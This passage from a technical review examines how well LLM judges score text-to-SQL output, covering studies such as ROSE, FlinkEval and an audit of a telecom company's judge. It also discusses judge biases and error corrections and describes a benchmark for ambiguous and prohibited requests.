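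With this second prompt, the model judges agreed with execution accuracy on 76% to 90% of Spider questions, depending on the judge and the text-to-SQL system. Zhao and colleagues call this encouraging, but execution accuracy is sometimes wrong, and a perfect judge would disagree with it in those cases. Much of the agreement could also be chance, because both measures pass most queries. Correcting for chance using the pass rates gives a Cohen's kappa of only 0.31 to 0.59.

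The 70 expert-labelled pairs are better evidence. Execution accuracy agreed with the experts on 40% of them, and GPT-4o agreed on up to 78.6%. However, Zhao and colleagues picked the pairs at random from cases where a model judge and execution accuracy disagreed, so 40% isn't execution accuracy's usual rate of agreement with experts. A judge that always gave the opposite verdict to execution accuracy would score 60% on these pairs. GPT-4o's real advantage is therefore at most about 19 points, and the sample is small.

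### Fuller context and looser standards

FLEX (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) is designed to correct both the false acceptances and the false rejections of execution accuracy. According to *ROSE*, it gives a language model the complete context and has it judge whether the generated query is adequate. The model still uses the gold query as its reference, so a wrong gold query can mislead it.

Zeng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Taming SQL Complexity*, built a judge at Microsoft for Dataverse, the data platform behind its Dynamics 365 business software. They use a looser standard called weak equivalence. Two queries are weakly equivalent if they will most likely give the same results on the data used in practice, or if a trivial edit would make them equivalent. Query B could pass if a shop's customers rarely order twice in a month, but it would fail if many of them do.

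The system first compares the text of the two queries after tidying it. This step recognised 31 of 56 equivalent pairs without accepting any non-equivalent ones, so those pairs need no model call. GPT-4 then judges each remaining pair three times. If the verdicts differ, it judges the pair up to five times and the majority decides. The prompt can include the schema, the outputs and worked examples. GPT-4 is also asked to give the main reason for any difference, such as a missing join.

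Zeng and colleagues labelled 77 pairs by hand, 56 as equivalent and 21 as not equivalent. GPT-4's published scores are consistent with only 58 of these pairs being scored. On those, GPT-4 accepted 42 of the 47 equivalent pairs and rejected 9 of the 11 others, which gives a kappa of about 0.64. Of the 14 pairs it rejected, 5 were equivalent. A later version of the system scored 100% on the original test data, but Zeng and colleagues had been using that data to improve the system, so the score is weak evidence of how it would perform on new queries.

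In a test on 160 invented pairs, Zeng and colleagues changed the system to rewrite subqueries as joins and added Zhao and colleagues' made-up databases to the prompt. The judge then recognised 76 of 80 equivalent pairs, up from 49, but it also accepted 13 of 80 non-equivalent pairs, up from 8. Zeng and colleagues argue that in business software, rejecting a useful query can do more harm than accepting one with a minor flaw. That may be true for someone exploring data, who will look at the result and ask again, but it is a poor standard for a figure that goes straight into a report.

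### ROSE's prover and refuter

*ROSE*, which Pei, Hou and colleagues published in April 2026, divides the judgement into two stages. A generated query that crashes scores 0. If it runs but its output differs from the gold output, a model acting as the "prover" decides whether it answers the question. The prover gets the question, the benchmark's notes, the schema, the generated query and its output, but not the gold query, so it can't reject a query just for differing from the gold one.

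If the prover accepts the query, a model acting as the "refuter" looks for reasons to overturn that verdict. It gets the gold query, both outputs and the prover's reasoning. Its instructions describe the gold query as a noisy reference and tell it to reject the generated query only for a clear error. It can also label the question ambiguous or the gold query wrong. If the outputs already match, the scorer skips the prover, and the refuter compares the two queries without their outputs.

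On the November data, query B returns 2, the same as the gold query, so it goes straight to the refuter. The refuter is told to reject almost the same mistake, a count of products in an inventory that leaves out `DISTINCT`. On the December data, query B returns 3 instead of 2 and goes to the prover, whose instructions list `COUNT(*)` as a wrong way to count customers who placed an order. If the model follows its instructions, query B fails in both months. Query A should pass, because its output matches and the refuter is told to accept equivalent logic.

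BIRD has a real case like query B. The question is how many accounts in one branch have running contracts, but the generated query counts loans. The result matches the gold output on the current data, but it would be too high if any account had two loans. ROSE marked the query as wrong and the experts marked it as correct, so the case counts as an error by ROSE. With OpenAI's o3 as the judge, 15 of ROSE's 29 disagreements with the experts on BIRD questions were of this kind. The experts' verdict is reasonable for a one-off question, but a company that reruns the query every month would be safer with ROSE's.

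### How closely each measure matches the experts

To compare scoring methods, Pei and colleagues collected 585 generated queries from systems tested on Spider and BIRD. Each query was judged independently by two graduate students from a group of five, all with experience in text-to-SQL research. The table shows how well each measure matched their verdicts. Measures that use a model as a judge used o3. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores, which imply that the experts considered 426 queries right and 159 wrong.

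| Measure | Kappa | Right queries rejected (of 426) | Wrong queries accepted (of 159) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.01 | 422 | 0 |
| LLM-SQL-Solver | 0.12 | 339 | 0 |
| Execution accuracy | 0.26 | 255 | 3 |
| FLEX | 0.57 | 119 | 4 |
| ROSE, prover only | 0.61 | 26 | 59 |
| ROSE, both stages | 0.80 | 39 | 9 |

The refuter helps mainly by catching wrong queries. The prover alone accepted 59 of them, and adding the refuter reduced that to 9 but caused 13 more false rejections. Separating the stages also helps. When Pei and colleagues put the same evidence into a single prompt, kappa on the BIRD queries fell from 0.81 to 0.66. ROSE is cheaper than FLEX, at $0.007 per query against $0.012, partly because more than half of the queries need only one call to the model.

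LLM-SQL-Solver scored lower than execution accuracy because it was far too strict. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the looser prompt passed more queries than execution accuracy did, so Pei and colleagues probably used the strict one. That prompt tells the model to look for any difference between two queries, and a strong model will usually find one.

Execution accuracy's kappa with experts would probably be higher on an ordinary benchmark run, because the 585 queries are not a typical sample. Only 174 of them (30%) matched the gold output. The systems that produced them usually match far more often, and CSC-SQL's larger model does so on about 70% of BIRD questions. The sample therefore has unusually many queries that execution accuracy could wrongly reject, and it wrongly rejected 255.

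The sample is also a weak test of false acceptance. The experts labelled only 3 of the 174 queries with matching outputs as wrong, although SpotIt had found many such queries whose outputs differ from the gold query's on other data. The labelling screen may have encouraged the experts to accept queries with matching outputs. It showed the gold query and whether the outputs matched, and it required a written comment for a "no" but not for a "yes".

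Pei and colleagues kept only the queries on which both experts agreed. They acknowledge that this may exclude borderline and ambiguous cases, which are the hardest for a judge. The kappa of 0.80 therefore applies to fairly clear cases, and agreement would probably be lower across all the queries a company's users ask.

ROSE's agreement with experts also depends on the judge model. Its kappa fell to 0.70 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepted 14 wrong queries, up from 9, and to 0.64 with DeepSeek-R1, which accepted 21. ROSE still beat FLEX with each model. On the BIRD queries alone, ROSE's kappa was 0.57 with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, compared with 0.81 with o3. Pei and colleagues recommend publishing the judge's name and release date with every score, because ROSE scores from different judges aren't comparable.

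### GPT-5's jump from 56% to 89%

Pei and colleagues then used ROSE with o3 to score 19 systems on BIRD Mini-Dev. GPT-5 with a plain prompt scored 55.74% on execution accuracy, well below the best systems, but 88.93% under ROSE, the highest score of the 19.

| System | Execution accuracy, % | ROSE, % | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, plain prompt | 55.74 | 88.93 | +33.2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat, plain prompt | 52.13 | 72.21 | +20.1 |
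| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 52.20 | 71.37 | +19.2 |
| OpenSearch-SQL, built on DeepSeek-Chat | 69.37 | 80.96 | +11.6 |
| OmniSQL-32B, fine-tuned | 68.92 | 79.49 | +10.6 |
| CSC-SQL-32B, fine-tuned | 71.52 | 78.27 | +6.8 |
| CodeS-15B, fine-tuned | 50.77 | 49.01 | −1.8 |

They attribute the pattern to style. Most of the fine-tuned systems were trained on BIRD's training questions and learned how its annotators write queries, such as which columns they return. A general model writes queries in its own style and loses points for harmless differences. OmniSQL fits this explanation because it was trained mainly on a large synthetic collection and gains more under ROSE than the other fine-tuned systems. Jin and colleagues' finding that a version of CodeS-15B made the same `DISTINCT` mistakes as BIRD's annotators also fits.

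OpenAI developed both o3 and GPT-5, and a judge model may give higher scores to output that resembles its own. This bias could explain part of GPT-5's extra 13 points, but it can't explain most of the pattern, because DeepSeek-Chat gains slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Another reason to doubt GPT-5's score of 88.93% is that ROSE rejected 26 of the 216 correct queries (12%) in the expert-labelled BIRD set. A judge with that error rate would pass only about 88% of a system's queries even if all of them were correct. Taken at face value, GPT-5's score would mean that it made almost no mistakes on a benchmark where skilled humans scored 92.96%. GPT-5 may write fewer queries that are correct only on the current data, which account for many of ROSE's false rejections. Or o3 may accept too many of GPT-5's wrong queries. Pei and colleagues' results don't show which explanation is right, because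 none of the 585 labelled queries came from GPT-5 and they report the 19 scores only with o3.

The ROSE paper also attributes much of the gap between the two measures to faults in the benchmark. For four leading systems, about 45% of the disagreements were on questions whose gold query ROSE had labelled wrong, and another 10% were on questions it had labelled ambiguous. In a manual check on the expert-labelled set, o3's labels were correct in 84% and 91% of cases, compared with only 62% and 52% for DeepSeek-R1, so a weaker judge would be a poor tool for finding faulty gold queries.

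### AgentNLQ's 97% agreement

Bogdanov and colleagues at JPMorganChase report a semantic accuracy of 78.1% on BIRD for AgentNLQ, their text-to-SQL system. They say their judge agreed with human reviewers over 97% of the time. On two sets of questions, one about finance and one about European football, the reviewers disagreed with 4 of the judge's 235 verdicts, which gives a kappa of 0.96, much higher than ROSE's.

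The reviewers read the judge's verdicts and marked the ones they disagreed with, which tends to produce more agreement than labelling the same cases without seeing the verdicts. Only one team member reviewed each set, so it is unclear how often two reviewers would have agreed.

The judge's task was also much easier than ROSE's, because it only had to check whether the gold values appeared in the generated output, even alongside others. If the gold answer is 71, an answer of "71, 72" passes. The 78.1% is therefore closer to a lenient execution accuracy than to semantic accuracy, and the high agreement shows mainly that GPT-4o can compare two small tables. The judge's four errors were all false acceptances, among the 78 outputs that the reviewers considered wrong.

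Such a judge can't recognise a faulty gold query either. The BIRD notes for one set of questions define total price as amount times price, but several gold queries use only one of the two columns. AgentNLQ followed the definition, and the judge marked its answers wrong. When Bogdanov and colleagues corrected these cases, one version's score on that set rose from 65.6% to 71.9%.

### A panel of judges for streaming data

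Comparing outputs is barely possible for some queries. *FlinkEval*, a benchmark published by researchers at IBM and the data company Confluent in November 2026, tests SQL for Apache Flink, software that processes events as they arrive. A streaming query might count each customer's orders in five-minute windows. Its result keeps growing, and Flink may withdraw or correct earlier rows when late events arrive. Two correct queries can return different rows because one ran for longer. A fair comparison would have to replay the same events to both, stop them at the same point and account for the withdrawn rows.

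Gliozzo and colleagues therefore don't report execution accuracy and instead use three models as judges (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.6 Flash). Two of them independently grade each query as pass, maybe or fail, and the third settles any disagreement. Only a pass counts towards the score. In a test of five models on 666 questions, the third judge was needed for 483 of 3,330 queries (14.5%).

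The judges sometimes passed queries that failed to run. GPT-6 Astra passed on 79.3% of the questions, but only 68.3% of its queries both passed and ran without an error. Most of the difference comes from 81 queries that write results to another table. All of them failed to run, many because that table didn't exist in the test environment, but the judges still passed 72 of them based on the code.

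The most useful result comes from changing the judges' instructions while keeping the queries the same. GPT-6 Astra answered 600 questions in several versions, from fully specified to vague. The judges scored every answer twice, first under instructions that treated the gold query as defining what the question meant, and then under instructions that treated it as one acceptable reading among others.

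| Version of the question | Gold query fixes the meaning, % passed | Gold query is one reading, % passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 79.5 | 79.7 |
| Vague, with three clues | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| Vague, with one clue | 40.2 | 73.2 |
| Vague | 27.0 | 74.8 |

For the vague questions, changing only the instructions changes the score by 48 points. Gliozzo and colleagues give the example of an insurance manager who asks which policies are about to expire. The gold query returns active policies that end in the next 30 days. A generated query that also returns cancelled policies contradicts the gold query, but it is a plausible reading because the manager never mentioned cancellations. A query that returns policies that expired last year is wrong under any sensible reading. The higher score measures how often GPT-6 Astra gave a plausible answer, and the lower score measures how often it guessed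 the intended meaning. Managers need the intended meaning, so the higher score alone would be too optimistic for a company whose staff ask short questions.

*Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* used a blind comparison to argue that human-written gold queries are only one reasonable answer to an open-ended question. Its judges gave the generated queries an average of 9.00 out of 10 and the gold queries 8.85. But in side-by-side comparisons, they found the generated query adequate or better in only 46% of cases. These results conflict, so they only weakly support preferring the generated queries.

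In *FlinkEval*, the two sets of instructions also led to different verdicts on many individual queries, which the totals don't show. On the fully specified questions, where the verdicts should match, the pass rates differ by only 0.2 points. But 59 queries passed only under the looser instructions and 58 only under the stricter ones, together almost a fifth of the 600 queries. An earlier wording of the looser instructions gave pass rates of 87% to 88% on the more fully specified versions, 8 or 9 points higher than the final wording gave on the same queries.

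Gliozzo and colleagues did not check the looser verdicts against human labels. GPT-6 Astra also served on the panel that judged its own queries.

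## Audits of model judges and their known errors

Companies also rely on model judges whose verdicts nobody has compared with human labels. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) checked one that was already in use. On contested queries, the judge agreed with people hardly more often than expected by chance.

### A judge in daily use

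The judge is the last step in a system that produces test questions, with SQL answers, about a telecom company's customers. The customer table has 43 columns and 604,146 artificial rows, which keep the oddities of the real data, such as true and false stored as text. One model writes a question and three others write SQL for it. If at least two of the three queries return the same result, the question goes forward, and models debate the rest.

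The judge, OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini, gets the schema, the question, the SQL and the first ten rows of the result, but no gold query. It labels the SQL as faithful to the question, faithful with a minor issue, or unfaithful. The audit counts SQL with a minor issue as correct. The judge's mistakes can spread to an internal tool with about 30 daily users and to the data the company uses to train its own models.

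The audit began when analysts noticed the judge rejecting sensible queries for invalid reasons. Liu and colleagues labelled 234 queries, most of which the judge had flagged, and found 192 right and 42 wrong. The judge had rejected 148 of the 192 right queries (77.1%) and accepted 6 of the 42 wrong ones. It agreed with the human labels on only 34% of the queries, compared with 32% expected by chance (kappa 0.04). On another 200 queries, which they described as a random sample, kappa was 0.42.

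Both figures are needed. A set of mostly flagged queries includes many of the judge's false rejections but leaves out most of the queries it rightly passed, so 0.04 makes the judge look worse than it is in ordinary use. A random sample gives a fairer overall figure but contains few flagged queries, so the causes of the judge's errors are hard to find.

The second sample may not be entirely random, though. Qwen3.6-27B, another judge in the audit, flagged exactly 40 of the sample's 200 queries (20%) but only about 10% of the collection they came from. A random sample would be very unlikely to differ this much from the collection, so 0.42 may not be the exact figure for ordinary use either.

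### An invented rule

The judge's most common error involved a column of income grades with the values A, B, C, D, E and z, plus missing values. In the company's data, E and z are valid codes for "other" and "not provided", so a correct query for the number of customers in each grade would return rows for both. When these codes appeared in the results, the judge often treated only A to D as valid and rejected the query for "including invalid grades", although none of the questions required leaving out any grade.

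Liu and colleagues attribute 98 of the 148 false rejections (66%) to this error, which they call grade hallucination. The count is rough because they sorted the judge's written reasons by keyword. A second coder put only 68% of the 98 in the same category. This check adds little because the second coder was gpt-4o-mini, which was itself under audit, although the paper describes the coder as a different model from any audited judge.

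They then tried four other prompts on the same 234 queries.

| Prompt | Kappa | Right queries rejected | Wrong queries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.04 | 77% | 14% |
| Reason step by step first | 0.32 | 4% | 71% |
| Detailed definition of "unfaithful" | 0.33 | 11% | 58% |
| No result rows | 0.37 | 7% | 60% |
| Flag only if the SQL breaks a condition in the question | 0.23 | 7% | 74% |

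Removing the result rows worked best, correcting 93 of the 98 verdicts based on invented grade rules. But with every new prompt, the judge accepted most of the wrong queries. Kappa rose mainly because the set has far more correct queries than wrong ones. A company that uses the judge to keep wrong numbers off a dashboard might be worse off with the prompt that omits result rows, because it lets through about 25 of the 42 wrong queries, up from 6.

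### Stronger judges

Replacing the model helped much more than rewriting the prompt. The table gives each judge's cost per 1,000 queries and its kappa with the human labels under the original prompt.

| Judge | 234 mostly flagged queries | 200 other queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.04 | 0.42 | $0.40 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.63 | 0.67 | $1.30 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.72 | 0.94 | $0.10 |
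| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.93 | $30 |

The first column is unfair to gpt-4o-mini because its own flags determined which queries went into the set. The other judges' worst cases may be on queries outside it. The second column is a better comparison, and the gap there is still large.

Qwen costs little because it is an open model that the company runs on its own hardware. To compare it with Opus more closely, Liu and colleagues labelled 96 queries on which the two had given different verdicts. Qwen matched the human label on 57 and Opus on 39, a difference that could be due to chance, so the audit doesn't show that either is more accurate. The company now uses Qwen for routine checks because it costs 1/300 as much as Opus.

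These results come from one company's data in one language, and only 42 of the 234 queries are wrong. Two of the paper's authors wrote the labels, but an outside annotator who saw neither those labels nor the models' verdicts agreed with them at a kappa of 0.85, so the labels are probably sound. Anthropic doesn't give Opus a dated version number, so its results could change without notice.

### Voting among judges

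A second judge can make the results worse. When Liu and colleagues combined gpt-5.4-mini with gpt-4o-mini and rejected a query only when both judges did, kappa fell from 0.63 to 0.57. When they rejected a query if either judge did, it fell to 0.07. The two judges disagreed on 154 queries, and gpt-5.4-mini was right on 142 of them, so the weaker judge mostly added errors. gpt-5.4-mini and Qwen disagreed on only 19 queries, of which one was right on 12 and the other on 7. Checking how often each judge is right when they disagree is a useful test before adding a judge to a panel, and it needs only a small labelled set.

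A majority vote of gpt-5.4-mini, Qwen and Opus gave a kappa of 0.73, about the same as Qwen alone. Liu and colleagues raised kappa to 0.79 by accepting a verdict only when all three judges agreed and sending the other queries to a person. Coverage was then 89.7% (210 of 234 queries). The gain comes from excluding the hardest cases. Any one of the three judges would also score 0.79 on those 210 queries, because their verdicts are identical. Adding gpt-4o-mini as a fourth judge cut coverage to 29%.

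Prompting a single judge to reason step by step before giving a verdict may be a simpler way to get the same benefit. With this prompt, Qwen and Opus each reached a kappa of 0.79 on all 234 queries without abstaining. The margins of error are too wide to say which method is best, but a single Qwen judge costs far less than a panel, at $31 per 1,000 queries.

Human review of the undecided queries could also take longer than the paper estimates. It assumes a reviewer checks about three queries a minute, but the experts in *LLM-SQL-Solver* took about ten minutes per pair. At that speed, reviewing the roughly 100 undecided queries in every 1,000 would take about 17 hours.

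### How judge errors distort a score

When a company uses a judge to measure a system's accuracy, the judge's errors change the score in a predictable way. Let a be the share of answers that are really correct, r the share of right answers that the judge rejects, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The share of answers that pass is then

$$s = a(1-r) + (1-a)f$$

On the 234 telecom queries, gpt-5.4-mini had a false rejection rate r of 4.7% and a false acceptance rate f of 35.7%. If it judged a system that was 60% accurate, the score would be

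$$s = 0.6 \times 0.953 + 0.4 \times 0.357 \approx 0.715$$

Out of 100 answers, the judge would wrongly pass about 14 and wrongly reject about 3, so the system would seem 11.5 points better than it is. Solving the equation for a gives the correction:

$$a = \frac{s-f}{1-r-f} = \frac{0.715-0.357}{1-0.047-0.357} \approx 0.60$$

The same errors also make systems look more alike, so a 10-point difference in real accuracy becomes about 6 points in the score. Very good systems score below their real accuracy, because they give the judge few wrong answers to accept and many right ones to reject. With these error rates, a system that is 95% accurate would score about 92%.

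The correction is only as accurate as the two error rates it uses. The false acceptance rate of 35.7% comes from 15 mistakes on 42 wrong queries, so the true rate could plausibly be between 23% and 51%. A score of 71.5% could therefore mean a real accuracy between 46% and 67%. With 400 labelled wrong queries instead of 42, the accuracy range would shrink to about 57% to 63%.

The error rates also have to come from cases like those being scored. When gpt-5.4-mini checked the gold queries for BIRD's 106 questions about a bank, it wrongly flagged 18 of the 79 that had no confirmed error (23%). Suppose a company's system were 60% accurate on data like the bank's and the judge's false acceptance rate stayed the same. The judge would give the system a score of about 61%, and correcting that score with the telecom error rates would lower it to 42%, much further from the true accuracy.

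*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) accounts for both error rates when estimating accuracy and allows them to differ between groups of outputs. A company could likewise measure the rates separately for simple counts and for multi-step financial reports.

The safest source of labels is a sample of the answers that the judge has scored. Liu and colleagues used this approach for the queries outside their set of 234. Qwen had flagged 10.4% of them and passed the rest. In the labelled sample, 36 of the 40 flagged queries were wrong, and all 160 passed queries were right. The estimated share of correct queries is therefore 89.6% plus a tenth of the flagged 10.4%, or about 90.6%.

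*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if a model judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. For example, if 400 human labels alone would give a precise enough score, a company using such a judge would still need at least 200.

### Errors found in other judges

Researchers have found several other errors in model judges, mostly with material other than analytics code.

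| Error | Main evidence | Evidence from analytics code |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudging questions the judge can't answer | finance, maths and reasoning answers | none in these experiments |
| Following a wrong reference | finance, maths and reasoning answers | a few SQL cases |
| Favouring the judge's own answers | finance, maths and reasoning answers | indirect signs only |
| Trusting comments and variable names | Python, Java and other general code | none in these experiments |
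| Favouring the answer shown first | summaries and general questions | none in these experiments |
| Changing verdicts between runs | general code | some, mixed with prompt changes |

A model's accuracy in judging one kind of material is weak evidence of its accuracy on another. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), 54 models graded 1,994 answers to questions about documents, with a correct answer to compare against. gpt-4o-mini reached a kappa of 0.71 with human annotators, who agreed with each other at 0.80. The same model did far worse as a judge of telecom SQL.

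Han and colleagues also warn against testing judges by correlation, because a judge's grades can correlate perfectly with the experts' grades even if they are always lower. Of the 36 judges whose grades correlated strongly with human grades, 9 failed a test of whether they agreed with people about as well as people agree with each other.

Model judges also have trouble grading responses to questions they can't answer. For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), experts labelled 1,200 answers to questions about finance, maths and reasoning. The table shows GPT-4o's kappa with the experts when it graded one answer at a time.

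| | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Questions it had answered wrongly | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Without a correct reference, GPT-4o was close to useless at judging answers to questions it had got wrong itself. The same is probably true of business questions. If a model doesn't know that refunded orders don't count as sales, it will write the wrong query and will also accept a query with the same mistake. Asking it to write its own reference first doesn't help, because the reference will contain that mistake too.

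A wrong reference can make a model judge less accurate than no reference. Krumdick and colleagues edited correct references so that they gave a wrong final answer. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the average kappa of five judges was 0.69 with the correct references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the wrong ones. The judges occasionally identified the mistake and disregarded the reference, but they mostly rejected correct answers that differed from it. This problem affects text-to-SQL evaluation because many of BIRD's gold queries are wrong, and several of them caused AgentNLQ's judge to reject correct answers.

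Judges in the same experiment also accepted wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves, and the gap was largest without a human reference. A model that makes a mistake when answering will often make it again when grading, which is a simpler explanation than favouritism. Either way, the result is a good reason not to let the same model write and check a company's queries. None of these answers were SQL, though, and the high score that o3 gave GPT-5 under ROSE is at most an indirect sign of the same problem.

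Comments and names in code can also mislead a judge. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took right and wrong solutions to 200 programming problems in each of five languages and edited them without changing what the programs did. The table shows GPT-4o's results for Python.

| Change to the program | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
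| None | 84.7% | 63.1% |
| Comment "correct code" added | 92.2% | 51.0% |
| Comments describing a different task | 60.5% | 82.5% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3% | 55.4% |

Asking the judges to write test cases first did not solve the problem. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. Judges of SQL could be misled in the same way, because language models often add comments such as "paid orders only" to queries, whether or not the filter is right. A company can delete comments before judging, but column names are harder to remove. Query B from the shop example would look more convincing if its count of orders were named `unique_customers`.

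Information outside the code can have a similar effect. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had judges choose the better of two pieces of code and added irrelevant notes about one of them. On a test-writing task, a GPT-based judge's accuracy fell from 77% to 63% when the note mentioned attractive formatting and trivia. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) found that reasoning models did better than models that didn't reason at length before answering, which chose the right code less than 60% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

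When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect its verdict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order of two summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Some of those summaries may have been about equally good, in which case the choice between them would have been arbitrary. A consistent preference for one position is more worrying. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that gpt-4o-mini mostly favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, a result compatible with chance. A judge that grades one query at a time avoids this problem. For comparisons, Krumdick and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and counted a tie if the choice changed.

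Judges can also give different verdicts on the same prompt. Zhao and colleagues recommend running the judge twice on the same cases and reporting the share that get the same verdict both times, because a small lead of one system over another may be random variation. Chance may also explain some of the verdicts that differed between the two sets of instructions in *FlinkEval*, and a second run with each set would help to show how many.

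### Twelve points from an unaudited judge

Results for a database of Chicago crime records show how much a published score can depend on a judge. In *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL*, Rao, Swarnakar and Syed (2026) tested two versions of a system with four prompts each. They ran 96 questions five times for each combination, which gave 3,840 answers. A fixed rule for comparing answers with the reference, which ignored row order and column names but not extra columns, passed 73.5% of them. Claude Haiku 5.5 then judged the 676 queries that had run but did not match the reference. It accepted 459, which raised the score by 12 points to 85.5%.

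Rao and colleagues acknowledge that no person checked any of these 459 verdicts. Many are probably right. According to the judge's explanations, some results had an extra column, and others gave weekdays as names instead of numbers. But the judge received at most the first 20 rows and 700 characters of each result, without the total number of rows. Some results had up to 77 rows, so it couldn't have detected a missing district in row 30. For every 10% of the verdicts that are wrong, the real score is 1.2 points lower than reported.

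The judge also affects which prompt seems best. For the simpler version of the system, adding four example queries to a list of rules raised the score from 77.3% to 83.5% under the fixed rule. When the judge's verdicts were included, the same change lowered the score from 93.1% to 91.5%. Rao and colleagues suggest that the examples taught the model to format its results like the references without making it right more often. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on the judge's unchecked verdicts being right.

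An audit would have been feasible. Because the same queries recurred, the 676 cases contained only 148 different pairs of generated and reference queries. At ten minutes per pair, an expert could check them all in about 25 hours, and checking a random half would give a useful estimate of the error rate.

The Chicago study also suggests that one audit isn't enough for a model that runs on someone else's servers. The system used gpt-oss-120b to restate query results in plain English. When the result was a single large number, the model copied it correctly only about 20% of the time in the early runs. One answer gave 2,158,806 arrests instead of 2,158,897. From a certain run onwards, it copied every such number correctly, although the researchers hadn't changed their code. They suspect the hosting provider changed something but couldn't confirm it. A hosted judge could improve or get worse in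 the same way, so a company should keep a small set of labelled examples and rerun the judge on it regularly.

### Cost, scale and faulty references

Despite these errors, model judges can check far more queries than people can. In the telecom audit, Qwen judged 1,248 queries in about 50 minutes on one graphics processor. A person taking ten minutes per query would need 208 hours. A judge with known error rates can therefore monitor every query a company runs, while experts label a sample and review the doubtful cases.

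Judges are also good at finding wrong gold queries. Liu and colleagues had their four judges check the gold queries for BIRD's 106 bank questions, and at least one judge flagged 65 of them. Two people reviewed the flagged queries and found 27 wrong gold queries (25.5% of the 106), 16 ambiguous questions and 22 false alarms. A separate annotator confirmed 23 of the 27. One question is about 2 September 1998, but its gold query filters on 20 August 1997. Another is about the oldest person, but its gold query returns the youngest. Wretblad and colleagues had checked the same questions by hand and found 22 wrong gold queries.

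Qwen alone caught 23 of the 27 errors, with 8 false alarms. These catch rates are somewhat inflated, because nobody reviewed the 41 gold queries that none of the four judges flagged, so any errors in them aren't counted. The judges still reduced the number of queries that people had to read by more than a third. People still need to check the flagged queries, because a third of them were correct.

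Faulty references can also make a judge look worse than it is. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reported that judges rejected many correct programs, and rejected even more when the prompt also asked them to explain and fix the fault. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models on short Python and Java programs. Under the original scoring, when asked for an explanation and a fix, the newer models rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct, while the judges in the first study rejected an average of 60.7%.

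Farrag then checked the labels. For one group of programs, the benchmark's tests defined the checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded had passed. After removing programs that failed stronger tests, he found faults in another 79 that were still labelled correct. Under the corrected labels, the judges rejected only 5.9% of the correct programs with the longer prompt and 3.7% when asked for a verdict alone. These rates may be slightly too low, because he looked for faults mainly among programs that the judges had rejected.

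The judges accepted about 1% of the faulty programs, while gpt-5.4-mini accepted 35.7% of the wrong telecom queries. Newer models may explain part of the difference, but the task was also easier. Each program came with a short written requirement that covered most of what it had to do, whereas a manager asking about sales rarely mentions refunds.

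## Tests of answers that depend on business definitions

Suppose a new customer, Cara, orders something from the shop in November and gets a refund. This adds the row (Cara, November, refunded, 40) to the original three-row orders table. How many customers bought something in November? The answer is 2 if only paid orders count as buying, and 3 if any order does. The shop's definition makes 2 correct, but someone with only the question and the table could defend either number.

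*ABISS* defines the problem formally. Let f(q, D, K) be the set of non-equivalent queries that correctly answer question q on database D, given the written knowledge K. Then

$$q \text{ is ambiguous if } |f(q,D,K)| \ge 2, \qquad q \text{ is unanswerable if } f(q,D,K)=\varnothing$$

Whether a question is ambiguous depends on the company's documents as well as on its wording. The manager's question has at least two valid queries without the refund rule in K, but only one with it. If the finance department later writes a second definition that counts refunded orders, the question becomes ambiguous again.

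### Four cases that a gold query handles badly

| Case | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous term | "How many customers bought something?" with no definition of buying | ask which orders count |
| Missing data | "How many customers came from the newsletter?" when no table records it | say that the data can't answer this |
| Changed schema | the shop has moved the payment status to a new column | use the new column, or decline if the information is gone |
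| Prohibited request | "Delete the refunded orders" from someone who may only read data | refuse |

A changed schema is most dangerous when the old column still exists but nobody updates it, because the old query then runs and returns an outdated number. In the other three cases, a scorer has no single query to use as a reference. Benchmark builders usually leave such questions out or pick one reading, and auditors then count the ambiguous ones as annotation errors.

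### WarehouseReliabilityBench

Lee built WarehouseReliabilityBench, a set of 400 tasks, to cover all four cases as well as ordinary questions. The tasks use two artificial data warehouses, one for an online shop and one for a software subscription business. An accepted result exists for 184 tasks, and the correct response to the rest is a clarifying question, an abstention or a refusal.

The benchmark has two main scores with different denominators:

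$$\text{Business Truth Rate} = \frac{\text{correct responses of any kind}}{\text{all tasks}}, \qquad \text{False Success Rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect answers}}{\text{all answers returned}}$$

A correct refusal raises the Business Truth Rate as much as a correct number does. This rate and the False Success Rate need to be read together because the False Success Rate ignores tasks on which the system gave no answer. A system could get a perfect False Success Rate of 0 by answering one easy question correctly and declining everything else.

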